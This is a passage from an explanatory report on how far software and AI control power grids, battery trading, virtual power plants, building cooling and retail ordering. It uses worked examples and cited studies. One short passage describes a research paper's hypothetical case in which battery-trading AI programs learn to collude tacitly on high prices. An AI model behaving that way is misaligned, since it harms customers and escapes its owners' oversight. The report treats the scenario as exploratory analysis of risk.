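The load-shedding relays are just as simple. On the European mainland, their first stage acts when the grid's frequency falls to 49 Hz. The method is crude because each stage cuts off the same block of customers whether the shortage is slightly or much larger than the previous stage could cover. A program that judged each emergency separately might cut off fewer people. PNNL, a US national laboratory, lists a project called HADREC that applies reinforcement learning to real-time emergency control, but this is research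 and still far from use in substations.

Machine learning may be more useful for the faults that ordinary relays miss. A broken line lying on dry ground can carry too little current to reach the relay's threshold, Is, but still kill someone or start a fire. A neural network can look for subtler patterns in the current. IEEE PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, a report from an engineering committee that specialises in relays, classes this as an emerging application. Stewart and colleagues count autonomous protection among the high-consequence uses of AI and think it may need a fallback system.

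### Generation control

Most faults and changes in demand don't bring the frequency near the load-shedding thresholds, because power plants respond first. A governor at each plant measures the frequency and raises the plant's output when the frequency falls. A common setting is a "droop" of 5%, meaning a 5% fall in frequency would take the plant from zero to full output. If the frequency falls by 0.1 Hz from 60 Hz, or 0.17%, a 300 MW plant with this setting adds 10 MW, ignoring the small band in which governors don't react.

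Governors stop the fall, but they don't bring the frequency back to 60 Hz. They have the same weakness as the simple rule for the tank, which left the level stuck at 3.25 metres. A second loop, automatic generation control, makes the remaining correction. Every few seconds, a computer in the control centre calculates how far its region is from where it should be, and this number is the area control error:

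area control error = (actual − scheduled net export) − 10B × (actual − scheduled frequency)

Net export is the power that flows out to neighbouring regions minus the power that flows in. B describes how strongly the region should respond to a change in frequency. By convention, B is negative and measured in megawatts per 0.1 Hz, so the formula multiplies it by 10 to convert it to megawatts per hertz. The full formula also has a small term for meter errors, which the example leaves out.

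Suppose a region should export 500 MW but exports only 480, while the frequency is 59.98 Hz instead of 60, and B is −100 MW per 0.1 Hz. Then:

error = (480 − 500) − 10 × (−100) × (59.98 − 60)
= −20 − 20
= −40 MW

The negative sign means the region is generating too little, so it must raise generation by 40 MW. Half of the increase makes up the missing export, and the other half is the region's share of restoring the frequency.

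The formula also prevents regions from correcting each other's problems. Suppose instead that a power plant fails in a neighbouring region. The frequency again falls to 59.98 Hz, but the governors in the first region respond by raising its exports to 520 MW. The first region's error is 20 − 20 = 0, so its computer does not adjust its plants. The neighbour's computer calculates a large negative error and raises generation there.

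When the error isn't zero, the computer divides the correction among plants that have agreed to take part and signals each one without human approval. People set the export schedule, the value of B and the list of plants, and operators can suspend the function and give instructions by telephone. This is closed-loop control over an entire region, and it normally doesn't use machine learning. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the company that runs most of the Texas grid, names frequency control as a possible use of reinforcement learning, but ERCOT's own uses of AI at the time were forecasting and checking market prices.

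### Dispatch every five minutes

Generation control makes small corrections without looking for the cheapest way to meet demand. Dispatch does that, about every five minutes in the large US markets. Suppose customers need 500 MW and there are two plants, each able to produce up to 300 MW. One costs $20 per megawatt-hour to run and the other $40. The dispatch program uses the cheap plant as much as it can:

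300 MW × $20 + 200 MW × $40 = $14,000 an hour

An even split would cost $15,000, and running the expensive plant at full output would cost $16,000.

If the line from the cheap plant can carry only 250 MW, the program has to choose the even split, and customers pay an extra $1,000 an hour. A real program does the same calculation for hundreds of plants and thousands of lines, and checks that the grid would survive the sudden loss of a line or plant. It then sends each plant a new output target. In some control rooms an operator approves the targets first, while in others they go out unless someone intervenes.

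Human operators sometimes adjust generators manually. In late July 2025, a major transmission outage coincided with very high demand at MISO, the grid company for 15 central US states and Manitoba, Canada. Its staff manually changed the output of eight generators to take load off other lines, according to MISO's *Operations Report* (September 2025).

Nothing in the example requires machine learning. With the same costs, limits and demand, the program produces the same answer every time. But it needs a forecast of demand a few minutes ahead, which often comes from a machine-learning model. If the forecast is 520 MW, the program assigns 220 MW to the expensive plant. If demand turns out to be 500 MW, there is a surplus of 20 MW. Generation control, which doesn't use AI, corrects small errors like this within seconds or minutes.

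Learned software can also affect a line's limit. Grid companies have traditionally used cautious fixed limits, although a line can carry more when wind or cold air cools it. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes AI tools that combine detailed weather predictions with a model of the line, so that operators can raise the limit on some days and lower it on others. If the 250 MW limit rose to 280, dispatch would cost $14,400 instead of $15,000. But if the tool overestimated the wind, the line would run hotter than its engineers intended. People still choose the highest safe temperature, but the learned software estimates how many megawatts the line can carry without exceeding it.

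A third use is to make the calculation faster. ERCOT limits the number of cases it studies in real time because its software takes so long to check many possible failures while optimising the grid. It suggests that machine learning might help. Argonne National Laboratory's *Artificial intelligence for improved grid operations and planning* describes a program that learns patterns from earlier solutions to a related problem, scheduling power plants. The program finds a schedule about 12 times faster than conventional methods, and MISO successfully tested an early version.

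Bad data can distort dispatch even when no AI is involved. ERCOT found that wrong input data caused most of its anomalous market prices, and that some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. It has been developing a machine-learning tool to find errors in the conventional dispatch program's data sooner.

### How a forecast decides which plants run

Many power plants take hours to start, so the grid company must decide well in advance which ones will be available for dispatch. Engineers call this unit commitment, and forecasts can matter much more for it than for decisions made five minutes ahead.

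Take the same two plants and suppose that tomorrow's forecast peak is 290 MW. The cheap plant could supply it alone for $5,800 an hour. But if demand reached 320 MW and the other plant needed six hours to start, the company would be 20 MW short. It therefore requires a reserve of, say, 30 MW above the forecast. The total is now 320 MW, so both plants must run. If the expensive plant can't run steadily below 100 MW, the cost becomes:

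190 MW × $20 + 100 MW × $40 = $7,800 an hour

The reserve costs $2,000 an hour, and most days nobody will use it. If the forecast had been 25 MW lower, at 265 MW, the total would have been 295 MW and the second plant would have stayed off. The forecast can therefore affect whether a plant starts, even though the forecasting program has no write access to the plant's systems.

Forecasting demand was one of the first uses of machine learning in power systems, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications in Modern Power Systems*. The task suits machine learning because a power company has years of past demand data and can compare its forecasts with actual demand every day. Demand also depends on the weather, the hour, holidays and people's habits in ways that are hard to write as rules.

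PJM, which runs the grid for about 65 million people in 13 eastern US states and Washington, DC, has two main short-term forecasts. One predicts hourly demand for the next seven days. PJM schedules most plants in the day-ahead market, which closes at 11 a.m., and at 6 p.m. it runs a further check on whether enough plants will be available. The other forecast covers the next six hours in five-minute steps and feeds the dispatch program, as PJM (2024) told the federal energy regulator.

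PJM used eight models for its hourly forecast (PJM, 2023). Some were neural networks, and others searched for past days similar to the coming one. PJM also described input from its dispatchers as key. A dispatcher may have information that the models lack, such as news that a storm has closed schools.

Errors in the weather forecast limit how accurate these demand forecasts can be. On the hottest days, each extra degree Fahrenheit adds about 2,600 MW to PJM's demand. A temperature forecast that is two degrees too low would therefore leave PJM about 5,200 MW short, the output of several large power plants, even if its model of demand were perfect.

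Demand forecasts are very accurate on ordinary days. RTO Insider's *load forecast error* page gives an average error of 1.17% for PJM's hourly peaks in November 2025. During a severe winter storm in late January 2026, though, PJM overestimated demand and its errors were relatively high. Overestimating is the safer mistake, since it mainly wastes money on plants that didn't need to run. But a model with a small average error can still be quite inaccurate on the few days when operators need it most.

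### MISO's attempt to forecast its own errors

During Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, MISO had to use emergency procedures, although it had expected days ahead to have enough power. Demand, plant failures and other conditions had departed from the forecasts by a total of 25 GW, MISO told Wisconsin legislators (MISO, 2024).

MISO has since built models that predict how uncertain the coming day is by combining the uncertainty in demand, wind, solar power, plant failures and trade with neighbouring grids. The results affect the reserve requirement and the spare capacity MISO wants before it accepts the schedule. Those numbers then go into the software that commits plants. In the example with two plants, this is like having a program set the 30 MW.

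*Operationalizing Uncertainty* (Campbell, 2026) shows how MISO turns the prediction into a decision. The model rates each hour's uncertainty as low, medium or high, and MISO then labels the whole day. MISO used to base that label only on the hour of peak demand, but its newer method also considers other hours. On 16 March 2026 the peak hour was medium but nine other hours were high, so the newer method labelled the day high. Campbell, who manages MISO's risk assessment, calls the model's label a recommendation.

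In December 2025, MISO stated that a machine-learning model was setting its short-term reserves. This is a larger role for AI than displaying a demand forecast, because the model's output changes how much generation MISO secures. But the model can't dispatch a plant, and MISO listed "automation" among its future plans for the system, which suggests that people still do some of the work between the model's prediction and committing generation.

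According to MISO's December 2025 report, the model missed all six high-risk days that autumn, although its overall accuracy was 92%. The report covers the 84 days from 1 September to 23 November. If accuracy means the share of days labelled correctly, a rule that never predicted high risk would have scored 78 out of 84, or 93%. MISO may calculate the figure differently, but overall accuracy is a poor measure of a model meant to find rare days.

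The season was mild and MISO did not have to take any emergency action, so the misses seem to have done little harm. RTO Insider's *MISO Usage, Outages Up in Fall 2025* reported that MISO told its board the predictor needed improvement. Campbell says an earlier test went better, when the larger reserves helped MISO have plants ready before Winter Storm Enzo. One storm and six missed days are too few to show how good the model is, and any system that learns from rare events will have the same problem.

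Another part of MISO's system is closer to a closed loop. MISO buys wind and solar forecasts from outside companies. Software checks how well each forecast is performing and automatically switches to another if one is missing, unstable or poor. The chosen forecast goes to the dispatch program. According to Campbell, switching has in some cases avoided an error of about 350 MW in the wind forecast. People decided which companies are on the list and what counts as a poor forecast.

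### What has changed since 2024

In 2024, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation asked companies how far they had got with different uses of AI, and 47 respondents answered on a scale from 0 to 5. Load forecasting averaged 2.83. Generating switching orders averaged 1.08, and no respondent rated it above "testing".

Switching orders are the written steps for opening and closing equipment, often so that a crew can work on a line. If a step is missing or in the wrong order, the crew may touch a live conductor. This is probably why companies were more willing to let AI predict tomorrow's demand, where they can compare its forecast with others and correct it later.

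The survey was small and is now old, but a separate survey by the International Energy Agency supported the same conclusion. CSIS reports that 70% of the grid operators in the agency's survey used AI to manage and plan their assets, while only 23% used it in daily operations such as load forecasting. The operators preferred to keep AI in an advisory role for critical decisions.

By August 2025 ERCOT had machine-learning tools that forecast how much energy the batteries on its grid would hold and how much electricity large flexible customers would use. The tools average the predictions of several models and update every hour. People see the results in a web tool for analysing the market. ERCOT described the broader adoption of machine learning as slow, partly because engineers find it hard to understand why a complex model gives a particular answer. Its data were also scattered and incomplete,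 and few of its staff had been trained for the work.

In 2026, grid companies have expanded these uses and added new ones in planning. PJM now has an AI tool called HyperQ, from Google's Tapestry project, that reviews applications to connect new power plants. For instance, it checks whether applicants have proved that they control the site. Aftab Khan, PJM's chief strategy officer, described the tool in October in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026). He also wrote, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid". He expects AI to give operators better information and more time to decide.

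MISO's plans are more ambitious. It intends to work with Microsoft to use AI to "detect, diagnose and respond to grid conditions", according to the American Public Power Association. "Respond" could mean anything from alerting an operator to sending a command to a power plant, so it isn't evidence of autonomous control by itself. In April, EPRI (2026), the US power industry's research institute, presented applications with clearer roles. They help with alarms, weather displays, planning studies and plant schedules.

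Researchers also want operators to be able to check far more possible futures before acting. At the July launch of a large US government research programme, Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory described models, trained on voltages, power flows and frequencies, that estimate the state of the grid directly instead of solving its physical equations from scratch each time. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reported that he claimed speedups of up to a thousandfold. But a fast approximation can be wrong, so a company would probably want to run the slower calculation on any case that looked important.

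The 2025 and 2026 evidence therefore shows that AI has more influence over schedules and reserves than the 2024 survey suggested, but it doesn't show a similar change in switching. None of these companies has described a machine-learning program that both writes and carries out switching orders on its major lines.

### Teaching a program to reroute power

Letting AI switch power lines on and off would give it much more direct control of the grid. Operators can relieve an overloaded line by changing which other lines are connected, without asking any plant to change its output. Han, Xu and Hill (2026), in *Power Grid Topology Control*, argue that grid companies use switching far too little. Switching is cheap because the remotely controlled circuit breakers already exist and can often survive tens of thousands of operations.

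Suppose a power plant at A sends 150 MW to a town at C. One line runs directly from A to C, and two more form a route through B. The three lines are identical, so the route through B has twice the reactance (opposition to alternating current) and carries half as much power as the direct line. The direct line carries 100 MW and the route through B carries 50 MW. If the direct line can carry only 90 MW, it is overloaded. Disconnecting it sends all 150 MW through B, which removes the overload if the lines on that route can each carry 160 MW.

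But with this solution, the town loses its supply if either remaining line fails. Grid companies normally require the system to survive the loss of any one major component, so a good program has to check the effects of possible failures as well as the present flows. It also has to find a safe order for the switching steps.

Choosing which lines to open or close is difficult because there are so many combinations. Just 20 lines can be arranged in more than a million ways, and a real grid has far more. Operators can rely on experience and a list of familiar moves, but they can't examine every arrangement. Reinforcement learning seems a natural candidate, since a program could learn which arrangements are worth considering.

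RTE, the company that runs France's high-voltage grid, began a series of competitions called "Learning to Run a Power Network" in 2019. Teams submit a program that operates a simulated grid in five-minute steps. The program can switch lines on or off, rearrange the connections inside substations and change the output of power plants. If a line stays overloaded for too long, the simulator disconnects it, and its power moves to other lines, which may then overload. A blackout ends the run. One 2020 competition included an opponent that disconnected lines without warning, and another varied the share of renewable energy.

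A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both. Its neural network produced a short list of promising actions, and the program then simulated their effects and rejected those that broke the rules. The winning team in the 2022 competition adapted AlphaZero, the method DeepMind's program had used to master chess and Go. In *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022), Dorfer and colleagues reported that it reduced the average change required in power plants' output by 60%.

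These results are strong evidence that learned programs can find useful switching moves, but weaker evidence of how they would perform in a real control room. The programs could test their moves on a simulator much like the one used to score them, and a rare blackout only lost them some points. A real grid has faulty measurements, crews at work and equipment that doesn't always open on command.

Later work has moved towards helping operators. The European research project AI4REALNET, whose partners include RTE and the Dutch-German grid company TenneT, studies how people and AI can work together to run grids, railways and air traffic. TenneT has also developed GridOptions, a tool that proposes switching plans for the next day and leaves the choice to the company's operators. No grid company appears to have given a program from these competitions live control of its high-voltage lines.

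Grid operators might have reason to object if a neighbour used AI. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes thousands of simulations in which researchers gradually increased the number of operators that had AI. The performance of the whole grid eventually began to slip because operators without AI struggled to respond to the unexpected moves of those that had it. A competition with a single program in charge would not reveal this problem.

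### Isolating faults in local networks

Automatic switching is already common closer to customers. Imagine a local line with a circuit breaker at its start and three sections in a row, each with 400 customers. A tree falls on the middle section. A typical system then works as follows:

1. The breaker opens, and all 1,200 customers lose power. It may close again once or twice in case the fault was brief, such as a branch that touched the line and fell off.
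2. Sensors show that the fault current passed the first switch but not the second, so the fault must be in the middle section.
3. The switches on both sides of that section open.
4. The breaker closes, and the first 400 customers get their power back.
5. If a neighbouring line has enough spare capacity, a switch connects it to the third section and restores another 400.

The remaining 400 wait for a repair crew. The automatic steps can take less than a minute, and in many installations they run without human approval. They need measurements, communications and a few rules, but no machine learning.

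RAND and Stewart et al. both write that grid operators already use AI to monitor lines and isolate faults. Stewart et al. cite an article by Plexigrid, a company that sells grid software. The claim may be correct for some systems, since a learned model could, for example, estimate where a fault lies when there are few sensors. But customers and journalists who see only that the power came back within a minute can't tell whether AI was involved.

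AI could also control voltage in local networks, especially where many houses have solar panels. Stadtwerk am See, a utility in southern Germany, worked with several research institutes on prototype AI controllers. Using data from an industrial estate in Friedrichshafen, they successfully simulated controlling its grid, according to NS Energy's *DSOs Turn to AI for Grid Stability*. The utility had already used algorithms without AI for a similar purpose. Many local grid companies have few measurements from individual lines, so they would have to install more sensors before any controller, with or without AI, could detect what needs correcting.

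### Does AI already dispatch the grid in China?

Chinese companies have brought reinforcement learning closer to use in control rooms than the RTE competitions did. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation and Control* (2020), by Diao, Shi and colleagues, describes a prototype at the control centre of State Grid's company in Jiangsu province. The prototype exchanged data with the control system every five minutes and calculated settings that would keep voltages within their limits and reduce the energy lost in the lines. The trained program calculated these settings in less than a second.

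The AI program's task in Jiangsu was limited to regulating voltage and losses, and did not include deciding how much each power plant should produce. Its designers chose both aims and the limits on the lines. The published results come from calculations on snapshots of the real grid. They show that the program could find good settings under realistic conditions, but they don't establish that its commands went to equipment without an operator's approval.

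The prototype is also six years old, and State Grid may well have gone further since. To show that AI now dispatches part of China's grid, the company would need to identify the plants that receive the program's targets and say whether an operator approves those targets. It would also need to distinguish the learned program from the conventional optimiser, because power plants in Texas also routinely receive automatic targets every five minutes.

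## What do batteries, buildings and electricity-trading software decide on their own?

A dispatch program can only choose among the offers it receives. Another program often writes the offers for a large battery, and nobody checks each one before it goes to the market. Similar software decides when thousands of parked cars charge and how cold to make the water that cools a data centre. Most of this equipment belongs to households and businesses, not grid companies, but in total it can shift as much power as a large power station produces.

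### How a battery program bids

A battery earns money mainly by buying electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. Suppose a battery buys 100 MWh at $20 around midday, when solar panels produce the most. It loses 10% of the energy in charging and discharging, so it has 90 MWh to sell in the evening at $80:

90 MWh × $80 − 100 MWh × $20 = $5,200

This profit doesn't account for battery wear from each cycle. If the owner puts the cost of that wear at $25 per megawatt-hour sold, the profit falls to $2,950.

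A bidding program repeats four steps through the day:

1. Forecast the price in each coming interval, using forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output.
2. Find the charging plan with the highest expected profit that stays within the battery's limits.
3. Turn the plan into bids and submit them to the market.
4. Charge or discharge as the market instructs, then update the forecasts and start again.

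In the second step, the program maximises something like this:

profit = Σ (price × energy sold − price × energy bought − wear cost × energy sold)

The sum runs over all the intervals in the plan. The stored energy has to stay between zero and the battery's capacity, and the battery can't charge or discharge faster than its rated power. A battery that draws at most 50 MW needs two hours to take in 100 MWh, so the program has to find two cheap hours. The method resembles the model predictive control used in refineries, but it optimises earnings instead of a tank's level. Machine learning matters most in the first step, forecasting prices, because even a perfect optimiser will lose money if the forecast is bad.

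The forecast also affects the price at which the program offers its energy. Suppose the price is $60 at 6 p.m. and the program forecasts $80 at 8 p.m. It can sell the 90 MWh only once, so it offers the energy at $80, and the grid company's dispatch program leaves the battery idle at 6. If the 8 p.m. price turns out to be $30 and the battery sells then, the owner has given up $2,700. Customers may also have paid a little more at 6 p.m., because a cheap source of power was held back.

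Tesla's *Autobidder* is a commercial program of this kind. It forecasts prices, demand and generation, then bids and dispatches large batteries at more than 30 sites, with a total capacity of over 8 GWh. That is a small part of the company's business. Tesla has installed more than 132 GWh of storage since 2016, according to ESS News' *Tesla deploys 13.5 GWh of energy storage in Q2* (2026), so Autobidder handles roughly 6% of it. (The larger figure may well include home batteries.)

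According to Tesla's overview of its Autobidder software, battery owners choose a strategy that fits their business objectives and appetite for risk. Autobidder then trades continuously, using an optimisation model whose parameters a human operator sets and adjusts. A cautious owner might keep a fifth of the battery's energy in reserve in case prices rise suddenly. The software also accounts for each action's effect on the battery's warranty and maintenance agreement, so that it doesn't wear out the cells for little extra revenue. Tesla's engineers monitor the software's performance and market conditions.

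Other limits lie outside the program. A battery's own protection system disconnects cells that get too hot or too full, regardless of the bid, and markets normally cap the prices anyone can offer. Tesla also guarantees some owners a minimum yearly revenue, so it loses money itself if Autobidder trades badly. That is probably a better reason to trust Tesla's supervision than its claim that its sites rank near the top of their markets.

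### Trading without touching any equipment

In some electricity markets, companies can trade with each other continuously until shortly before delivery. Suppose a wind farm has sold 100 MWh for the hour from 6 p.m., and a new weather forecast cuts its expected output to 80 MWh. The owner has to buy the missing 20 MWh or pay for the shortfall. Forecasts change all night, so companies have a good reason to let a program make these trades. The program then places the orders, while the trader decides how much it may buy, at what price and with how much risk.

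A trading program, like a demand forecast, can influence which power plants run without having write access to their controls. Its effects are harder to predict than a single controller's because it reacts to other traders, many of which are also programs.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a paper by researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer institute for communication systems, describes a hypothetical smart grid in which trading programs collude without any agreement. If two batteries supplied most of a region's evening peak, either could win more sales by cutting its price. But if the programs trading for them learned from experience, each might find that cutting its price soon led the other to do the same, after which both earned less. They could then settle on high prices without exchanging messages. Customers would pay more, although both owners had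 asked only for a good return. The scenario is exploratory, so it is a reason to watch these markets but not evidence that collusion has happened.

### Cars and thermostats as a power station

A virtual power plant is software that coordinates many small devices so that they do some of the work of a power station. It can discharge home batteries, but much of its value comes from delaying consumption. Suppose a driver plugs in an electric car at 6 p.m., needs 21 kWh and will leave at 7 a.m. A 7 kW charger needs only three of those 13 hours, so the software can pick the three cheapest, and it can pause charging if the grid suddenly runs short of power.

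With *Intelligent Octopus Go*, Octopus Energy's British tariff for electric cars, the driver enters how much charge the car needs and a time between 4 and 11 a.m. when it must be ready. Machine learning finds the best time to charge. Nobody approves the schedule, but the driver can see it in an app, press a "boost" button to charge immediately, switch smart charging off, or unplug and leave. An optional cap, which Octopus Energy introduced in 2026, stops charging before the car reaches the more expensive rate. Ohme, which makes chargers that work with the tariff, says its software can't override a charging limit in the vehicle's settings.

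The software behind the tariff comes from Kraken, a company that grew out of Octopus. Kraken's *Building the largest EV VPP in the world* (2025) says the company could control more than 270,000 household devices by March 2025, with a combined load of over 1.7 GW. It also managed about half of the UK's grid-scale batteries. Kraken's *No coal for Christmas!* (2025) reports that by December the household load had reached 2.5 GW, alongside 3.2 GW of generation and large batteries. The company compares the total with Europe's largest coal plant.

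The comparison is generous because 1.7 GW across 270,000 devices is 6.3 kW each, close to the full power of a home car charger. The figure seems to include cars that are on the road or already full, so the load Kraken could shift at a given moment must be much smaller. The same caution applies to the figure for 1KOMMA5°, a German company whose Heartbeat AI software connects solar panels, heat pumps and cars. pv magazine Australia's *1KOMMA5° achieves 1 GW of shiftable load with its virtual power plant* (2026) reports that the company has reached 1 GW of "shiftable load" and is aiming for 20 GW.

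Data centres are now driving the largest plans for virtual power plants in the United States. In October 2026 Google expanded a deal with Voltus, a company that assembles virtual power plants, to more than 1 GW on PJM's grid (Howland, 2026, *Google supersizes PJM virtual power plant to more than 1 GW*). That would add nearly 3% to North America's existing virtual power plant capacity, according to Heatmap News' *Google Bets Big on Virtual Power Plants With 1 Gigawatt Voltus Deal* (2026). In June, Tesla, Sunrun and the thermostat company Renew Home announced a larger plan to offer data centres 16 GW from batteries and thermostats already in people's homes. They were still looking for customers in July.

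Utilities have so far used such schemes mainly in emergencies. According to Howland, emergency programmes accounted for 88% of the $523.6 million that customers and companies earned in 2025 from reducing demand on PJM's grid. Arizona Public Service can cut summer demand by 160 MW through customers' thermostats, according to *Your home could help run data centers*, an article from a Tucson news site. A scheme like that may need very little AI, because the utility could send every thermostat the same instruction to let the house get two degrees warmer between 5 and 7 p.m.

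A data centre can also reduce its own demand. In Computer Weekly, Adshead describes a trial in which software from Emerald AI cut a data centre's consumption by up to 40% while critical computing jobs ran as normal. In a simulated emergency, it cut the load by 30% in 30 seconds. A person could approve a ten-hour reduction in advance, but would hardly have time to approve one that must take effect within seconds.

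### Google's cooling system

Data centres were also an early place where AI moved from advice to direct control. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a program that recommended settings for fans, pumps and other cooling equipment, and staff decided whether to use them. The program saved around 40% of the energy used for cooling, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

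The staff found that carrying out the program's recommendations took too much effort and asked whether it could do so itself, according to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018). By August 2018 the AI was controlling the cooling directly at several data centres. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and sent the best permitted combination to the site.

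Google built eight safeguards into the system. The program discarded actions when its predictions were too uncertain, and checked the rest against limits the operators had set. The local control system then checked the commands again before carrying them out. Operators could leave AI mode at any time and return to the site's ordinary rules.

Google also restricted the AI to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, accepting smaller savings. Those savings rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. The program still surprised the operators, for instance by using cold winter weather to make the cooling water colder than normal. Like the controller at Yokkaichi, it used an unfamiliar method to achieve its owners' goal.

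*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted the 40% claim because it lacked peer review and nobody could reproduce it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning, since it might be a form of predictive control. That doubt is reasonable, but the program sends the cooling commands whichever method it uses.

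### From data centres to ordinary buildings

DeepMind and Google later adapted the method to two commercial sites and published much more detail. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments with Trane, a building-controls company. One site was a university campus. The other contained shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic, so its need for cooling changed much more with the number of people inside than a data centre's does.

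Every five minutes the program read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and which machines to run. It did this in several steps:

1. Generate 100,000 combinations of settings that the fixed limits allow.
2. Predict the energy use of each combination, along with 24 other quantities that have to stay within bounds.
3. Discard every combination that seems likely to break a bound.
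4. Usually choose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, with a penalty for uncertainty.

Occasionally the program instead chose a combination with a less certain outcome, to learn from the result, so it was experimenting on occupied buildings, though only within the limits. It also retrained its prediction model every day on the newest data, so its behaviour could change from day to day without anyone editing a rule. The objective and limits for each site stayed in a separate configuration file.

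The program could guarantee that a setting stayed in its permitted range, but it could only predict whether the resulting temperatures would stay in theirs. Luo and colleagues found it impossible to guarantee the temperatures, so they accepted small violations and adjusted the system by hand when necessary. The building's own control system checked each command and could change it, and it took over completely when the program had no safe option left.

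To measure the savings, the team let the AI and Trane's existing controller run the plant on alternate days, so that both faced similar weather. The AI used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other site. These savings are smaller than Google's, but the test was fairer because it compared the AI with a working automatic controller.

Other companies have since put learned controllers into live buildings. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists one at sites of the Canadian telecoms company TELUS and another that took over the heating and cooling of a 15,000-square-metre building in northern Europe in 2020. In 2025, a team led by Zhan reported savings of 14% to 21% in a production data centre. The technique clearly works outside Google, but it is much less clear how widely companies use it. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy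 Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) says that researchers who build accurate forecasting models seldom measure how much energy those models save in practice.

### One very cold week in Europe

Savings in single buildings don't show what would happen if everyone installed such software. To find out, Van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues (2024) used a computer model of Europe's electricity system in a RAND study, *The use of AI for improving energy security*. They simulated a very cold week in which the grid had trouble keeping homes warm, first without AI and then with three AI applications in widespread use.

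| Application | What it does | Effect in the simulated week |
|---|---|---|
| Load reduction | Runs heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more efficiently | Reserves more than doubled; average costs fell by around 10% |
| Load shifting | Moves consumption to cheaper hours | Little change in prices; better reserves and fewer sharp swings in demand |
| Wind-turbine control | Turns turbines so that they disturb the wind less for those behind them | Almost no savings |

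It makes sense that load reduction did best. The most expensive power plants run during a cold spell, so every megawatt that buildings don't use saves expensive generation and frees capacity to serve as reserve. Load shifting only moves demand to other hours, and few of those are cheap if demand is high all day.

However, the researchers assumed how much energy the software would save and calculated the consequences for the grid, without testing any AI. Better insulation that saved the same energy in the same hours would presumably have produced the same result. A single extreme week also can't show the effect over a whole year, and load shifting might look better in a mild, sunny week with very low prices at noon. Van Soest and colleagues caution that the poor result for grid-side applications, such as turbine control, may come from the limits of their approach. They also found that combining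 applications didn't always improve energy security further.

### Do the small decisions add up?

Taken alone, each of these systems is under delegated control. Battery owners set the strategy, drivers set the deadline, and building managers set the temperature range. Darius and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that no existing software agent sets its own goals without an overall goal from its developers. They wrote this in a background chapter and didn't survey deployed systems, but these batteries, cars and chillers are consistent with it.

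When the devices act together, they can have a much larger effect and are harder to stop. A driver who is unhappy with the schedule can unplug one car, but only Octopus, which runs the software, can stop all 270,000 at once. Because it checks on each car at intervals, its command to stop charging can be delayed by up to 30 minutes. If a faulty update made every connected car start charging at once, the extra demand could approach 1.6 GW, the output of one of the new reactors at Hinkley Point. The grid's automatic reserves and, in the worst case, its load-shedding relays would have to handle the first half hour.

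Small decisions can add up to control of something large, but here a company holds that control. Its staff set the whole fleet's goal, while drivers choose only what their own car needs. The drivers have still delegated control, though they may not realise how much they have handed over in total.

When many competing programs trade separately, there may be no one in charge of their combined effect. Suppose the programs running 100 batteries, each with a capacity of 50 MW, use similar forecasts and all plan to sell at 7 p.m. Together the batteries can supply 5,000 MW, which may be enough to push the price well below the forecast. If they bid into a central market, the dispatch program accepts only the power it needs, so the main harm is to the owners' profits. Devices that respond to prices without bidding cause more trouble for the grid, because the grid company sees only a sudden change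 in demand.

Ordinary timers can cause that problem without AI. If 200,000 drivers set them for the start of a cheap rate at 11.30 p.m., demand jumps by 1,400 MW within a minute or so. Smart charging can spread those starts across the night, so it may well be safer than the timers it replaces, provided that somebody knows which software controls which devices. Nobody in Britain has a complete record of this. Octopus Energy warns that two companies could send one home conflicting instructions in the same second, so it doesn't let customers on its car tariff sign their home battery up with another provider. A body called Elexon is due to start coordinating this market, but Octopus expects that to take at least 18 months.

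## Who decides in automated ordering, warehouses, ports and freight?

Like the owner of a battery, a retailer has to buy before it knows what demand will be. A large retailer makes this decision for millions of combinations of product and warehouse. People can't review them all, so software places many of the orders by itself, and did so long before companies marketed it as AI.

### The arithmetic of an order

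An ordering program forecasts demand, weighs the cost of running out against the cost of a surplus, and places the order. For example, a shop might order a product once a week. The program forecasts weekly demand as a normal bell curve, with an average of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20. Each unit that a customer wants and can't buy costs the shop $4 in lost profit, while each unit left over costs $1 in storage and markdowns.

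The program should keep adding units to the order until the next one is as likely to waste money as to save it, allowing for the difference in cost. That happens when:

chance of running out × $4 = chance of a surplus × $1

The two chances add up to 100%, so they must be 20% and 80%. In general:

share of outcomes to cover = shortage cost / (shortage cost + surplus cost) = 4 / (4 + 1) = 80%

The shop should therefore stock to the 80th percentile of demand, which for a normal distribution lies 0.84 standard deviations above the average:

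100 + 0.84 × 20 ≈ 117 units

With 117 units, shortages and surpluses cost the shop about $28 in an average week. If it stocked only the expected 100, they would cost about $40.

Most shops have stock left from earlier orders, so the program treats 117 as a target and subtracts what the shop already has. With 40 units on the shelf and 30 on a truck, it orders 47. Inventory planners call this a base-stock policy.

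As in dispatch and battery bidding, machine learning is usually used for the forecast, here the 100 and the 20. The $4 shortage cost and the $1 cost of an unsold unit are business decisions. If a manager thinks empty shelves drive customers away for good and raises the shortage cost to $9, the program stocks 126 units, enough to meet demand in 90% of outcomes. Nobody approves the larger order, but it follows directly from the manager's choice.

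### One policy for a million stock levels

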